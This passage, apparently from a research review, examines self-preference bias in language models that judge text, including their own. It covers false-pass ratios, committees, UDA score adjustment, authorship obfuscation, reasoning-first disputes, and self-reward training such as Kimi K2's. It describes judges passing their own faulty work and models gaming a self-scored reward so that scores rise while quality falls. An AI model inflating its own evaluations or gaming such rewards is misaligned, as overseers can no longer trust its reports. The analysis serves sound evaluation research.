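The researchers also gave judges the same IFEval criteria in other formats, and self-preference was worst when the judge had to choose between two replies. Judging each criterion separately is therefore an improvement, but it requires more reading. A judge given 30 criteria in separate requests must read a 10,000-token report 30 times, or 300,000 tokens. Comparing two such reports in both orders requires reading 40,000 tokens.

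### How to read a ratio of 20

A study should publish a judge's false-pass rates on both its own work and others', because the ratio between them doesn't show how often the judge was wrong. On code, GPT-5's rates were 38.0% for its own programs and 1.9% for others', a ratio of 20 and a difference of 36.1 points. Rates of 4% and 0.2% would give the same ratio but a difference of only 3.8 points. On HealthBench, GPT-5 had a higher ratio than Gemma-4B but a much smaller difference. A ratio also has little room to rise when a judge passes nearly everything. Gemma-4B's ratio on IFEval couldn't have gone above 1.04.

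Favouritism may not explain all of the 36 points. GPT-5 writes good code, so its bugs are often subtle, and judges in general found them harder to spot. When the researchers used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Even then, the two programs may have failed the same test for different reasons, one of which was obvious. When judging its own code, GPT-5 may also have repeated the misunderstanding that caused the bug.

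The published interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow as well. It assumes that GPT-5's 337 failed tests are independent, but LiveCodeBench has about 33 tests per program here, so a few dozen faulty programs could account for all the failures.

The researchers measured how much self-preference changed each model's HealthBench score, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. Gemma-4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6. But the two Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also overrated Gemma-4B's replies, by 3.9 points on average, so only about 7 of the 10.9 points seem specific to Gemma-4B as a judge. GPT-5 was already 8 points ahead of the next model, so the increase wouldn't have changed its rank. An increase of that size could have changed the ranking in the middle of the table, where three models were within two points of each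 other.

These HealthBench figures measure how far each judge departs from a majority vote of models, not from physicians' verdicts. The vote included one model from each of the five families, so each judge was compared with a vote that included either itself or a model from its own family. When the researchers removed the judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the ratio of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, rose from 1.00 to 1.26. Neither version of the vote would reveal a preference that all five families share.

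Across all judges, the ratio rose with the length of their own replies on HealthBench and code, which is a warning for anyone judging reports. Between the shortest and longest quarters of replies, it rose from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench and from 0.90 to 5.32 on code. IFEval showed no such trend, and results from even the longest of these texts may not apply to a report of several thousand words.

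### Committees and leaving out self-verdicts

The same researchers took the majority vote of a committee with one large model from each family. On code, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

GPT-5 has one of the five votes, so the committee passes a faulty GPT-5 program only if at least two other models make the same mistake. The judges did share mistakes, and a larger committee wouldn't correct an error that most of its members make. On criteria that every writer had failed, the right verdict is always "unmet", so any agreement above chance must come from shared errors. For these criteria, the judges' alpha was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code.

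The study is of little help in choosing committee members. The researchers analysed 2,497 possible committees, but they averaged the members' individual ratios instead of calculating how each committee would have voted.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* excluded models' judgments of their own text from its main analysis, which has almost no downside. But this doesn't address bias toward related models. GPT-5's false-pass rate on code by GPT-oss-120B was 12 times its rate on code from other families, so a fair ranking should also exclude a model's judgments of other models in its family.

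Leaving out self-verdicts can also introduce an error. Suppose three models write reports that all deserve a 6, and model A gives every report a 7 while B and C give every report a 6. A's report, scored by B and C, averages 6. The reports by B and C each average 6.5 because A is one of their judges. A ranks last only because it is a generous judge. Subtracting each judge's average leniency before averaging the scores corrects this, and that leniency can be estimated from texts that every judge has scored.

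Evaluators can also drop the criteria on which judges disagree. The rubric study found less self-preference on the criteria that remained, so disagreement is a useful sign that a criterion needs attention. But a disputed criterion may be badly worded, or it may describe a fault that only one judge can detect. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger in conversations about emergency referrals, which a medical study can hardly leave out. Rewriting the disputed criteria, or giving them to physicians, is safer than deleting them.

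These remedies are for the company with five models to rank. None of them improves a model's judgment of its own work, except perhaps using separate criteria.

### Statistical adjustment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, correct judges' pairwise choices without using any human labels. They start from Elo ratings, which chess players use:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

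In ordinary Elo, K is a constant, and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the 1 for a win with a softer value, such as 0.7. The network receives numerical descriptions of both answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to discount a win by whichever answer is more like the judge's. Training pulls the ratings from ten judges towards their average.

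The researchers then tested the adjustment on 100 new open-ended prompts. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the adjustment, judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above.

However, the plain average of the ten unadjusted judges correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, which is better than UDA's result. Averaging is therefore probably the better choice for anyone who already has verdicts from ten judges. UDA may be more useful when only one judge is available to rate new texts, because the network has already learned from the others. Each correlation covers only ten models, so none is precise.

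UDA does not help developers measure self-evaluation. It moves a model's rating of its own work towards the other judges' ratings, so the adjusted rating no longer shows how the model judged that work.

### Rewording to hide the writer

If a judge favours text that it recognises, disguising the text might reduce this bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five models that answered multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. The judges saw the passages but compared only the answers and the reasons given for them. When a judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, another model replaced two words of the judge's reasoning with synonyms. The judges then recognised and chose their own answers less often. People who compared 500 original and altered answers found them equally good.

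The researchers then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but both recognition and the preference for the judge's own wrong answers increased. With the difference in style gone, the judge was apparently choosing the answer it agreed with, which rewording cannot fix.

Some of these judges may not have favoured their own answers in the first place. Roytburg and colleagues retested three of them on the same reading questions. Compared with other models' losing answers, Llama-4-Scout favoured its own losing answers by 6.5 points, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B disfavoured theirs by 6.5 and 7.6 points.

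Replacing two words with synonyms is also unlikely to hide who wrote a 10,000-token report, because the choice of sources and the order of the argument may still reveal the writer. Heavier rewording could change the quality the judge is supposed to assess. Rewording is more promising as a test for bias. If swapping a few synonyms changes a verdict, and people can't tell which version is better, the verdict depended on something other than quality. Researchers should make the same swaps in other writers' texts, since any small edit can change a close decision. Mahbub and Feng did this, and the judges' choices shifted much more when the altered text was their own.

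### The dispute over reasoning first

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. This held for all five models on all three tasks. For Qwen2.5-32B on maths, for example, the rate fell from 71.0% to 56.2%. Models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length usually did better still, but they were different models judging different answers, so the reasoning alone may not explain the further improvement.

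Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment and called the benefit inconsistent. The table shows averages over the same five models, first without reasoning and then with it. Favouritism is how much more a judge backs its own losing answers than it backs other models' losing answers.

| Task | Picks its own wrong answer (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | Backing for its own losing answer (Roytburg and colleagues) | Favouritism (Roytburg and colleagues) |
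|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50% → 29% | 38% → 37% | 2 → 9 points |
| Multiple choice | 66% → 54% | 56% → 60% | 13 → 3 points |
| Short programs | 52% → 32% | 31% → 29% | 5 → 2 points |

The large improvement in the first column almost disappears in the second, perhaps partly because the two teams counted verdicts differently. Chen, Wei and colleagues let judges declare a tie, so a judge that declared more ties would choose its own wrong answer less often without becoming better at finding the right one.

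The third column gives a more favourable picture of reasoning than Roytburg and colleagues do. They write that self-preference rose on the multiple-choice questions, and the judges' backing for their own losing answers did rise. But their backing for other models' losing answers rose by more, so favouritism fell. It fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and task, though I would not put much weight on that count, because the numbers of losing answers with and without reasoning differ greatly and the comparison isn't like for like.

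The rubric study also found no benefit from reasoning. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet's ratio rose from 0.98 by default to about 1.6 with reasoning, while its accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92. GPT-5's ratio showed no clear trend as its reasoning effort increased.

The ratio of a judge's false-pass rate on its own text to its rate on other models' text can rise even when the judge makes fewer errors on its own text. Suppose reasoning cuts false passes from 36% to 16% on the judge's own text and from 37% to 10% on other models' text. The ratio rises from about 1 to 1.6, although the judge now misses fewer than half as many of its own failures. This would make rankings less fair but still help a developer who wants the model to find its own faults. Some of the dispute may therefore be about whether to measure the ratio or the errors on the judge's own text. All three studies used short, checkable tasks,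 so they can't establish whether reasoning helps with a long report.

### When self-scores become a reward

Training a model on its own scores can reinforce errors it fails to detect. Suppose a model writes four drafts of the report on electric buses. Two drafts wrongly conclude that the buses will pay for themselves. The model makes the same error when it judges, so it gives those drafts 8 and the two with the correct conclusion 7. Experts give the wrong drafts 2 and the correct ones 7.

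Training makes the higher-scoring kind of draft more likely. If three of the next four drafts contain the error, the average self-score rises from 7.5 to 7.75, and the experts' average falls from 4.5 to 3.25. The model appears to be improving while its reports get worse. An error that the model doesn't notice, and that has no effect on its scores, does less damage because training neither discourages nor directly encourages it.

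The model wrote all the drafts in this example, so the problem does not come from it favouring its own text over other writers'. Removing that favouritism would not prevent the problem.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used this kind of reward to train its model Kimi K2 in 2025. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report, the model produced several answers, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs against written criteria. Moonshot's technical report describes several safeguards. Some criteria forbid known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. Staff wrote further criteria for particular kinds of request. The company also kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, to keep its judgments tied to some objective results.

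That last safeguard depends on the model getting better at judging arguments and coverage as it gets better at judging checkable work, which may not happen. Moonshot also acknowledges that its criteria may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. Motwani and colleagues' story-writing experiment is more reassuring because professional annotators preferred the stories a model wrote after training on its own comparisons, but those stories were short.

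*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the criteria during training, with a different safeguard. A panel of models judges a set of held-out answers before seeing any proposed change to the criteria and without access to the training reward, so its verdicts can't drift along with the reward. For long reports, a panel of experts would be better, since models may all miss the same flaws.

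### Signs that a remedy has failed

A falling bias figure is not enough to show that a remedy works. Researchers should also look for these results:

1. The judges agree more with one another but less with people. This happened when Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer from UDA. The spread between judges shrank even further than with the full method, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 of the unadjusted judges.
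2. The ratio improves only because the judge has become more lenient with everyone else. If false passes stay at 20% on its own text and rise from 10% to 20% on other text, the ratio drops from 2 to 1 and the model is no better at finding its own faults.
3. The model starts to reject its own good work. A prompt that warns it against favouritism may reduce false passes and increase false fails by just as much, so a study has to count both.
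4. The correction works only on the texts used to set it. Researchers should fit it on some topics and test it on others, with new expert scores.
5. The model still misses planted errors. Experts can insert the same wrong figure or unsupported conclusion into the model's reports and into other writers' reports of similar quality. If the model finds the error less often in its own reports after the remedy, some of the bias remains. If it rarely finds the error in either, the larger problem is its judgment.
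6. During training, self-scores keep rising while scores from experts who don't know which version they are reading stay flat or fall.
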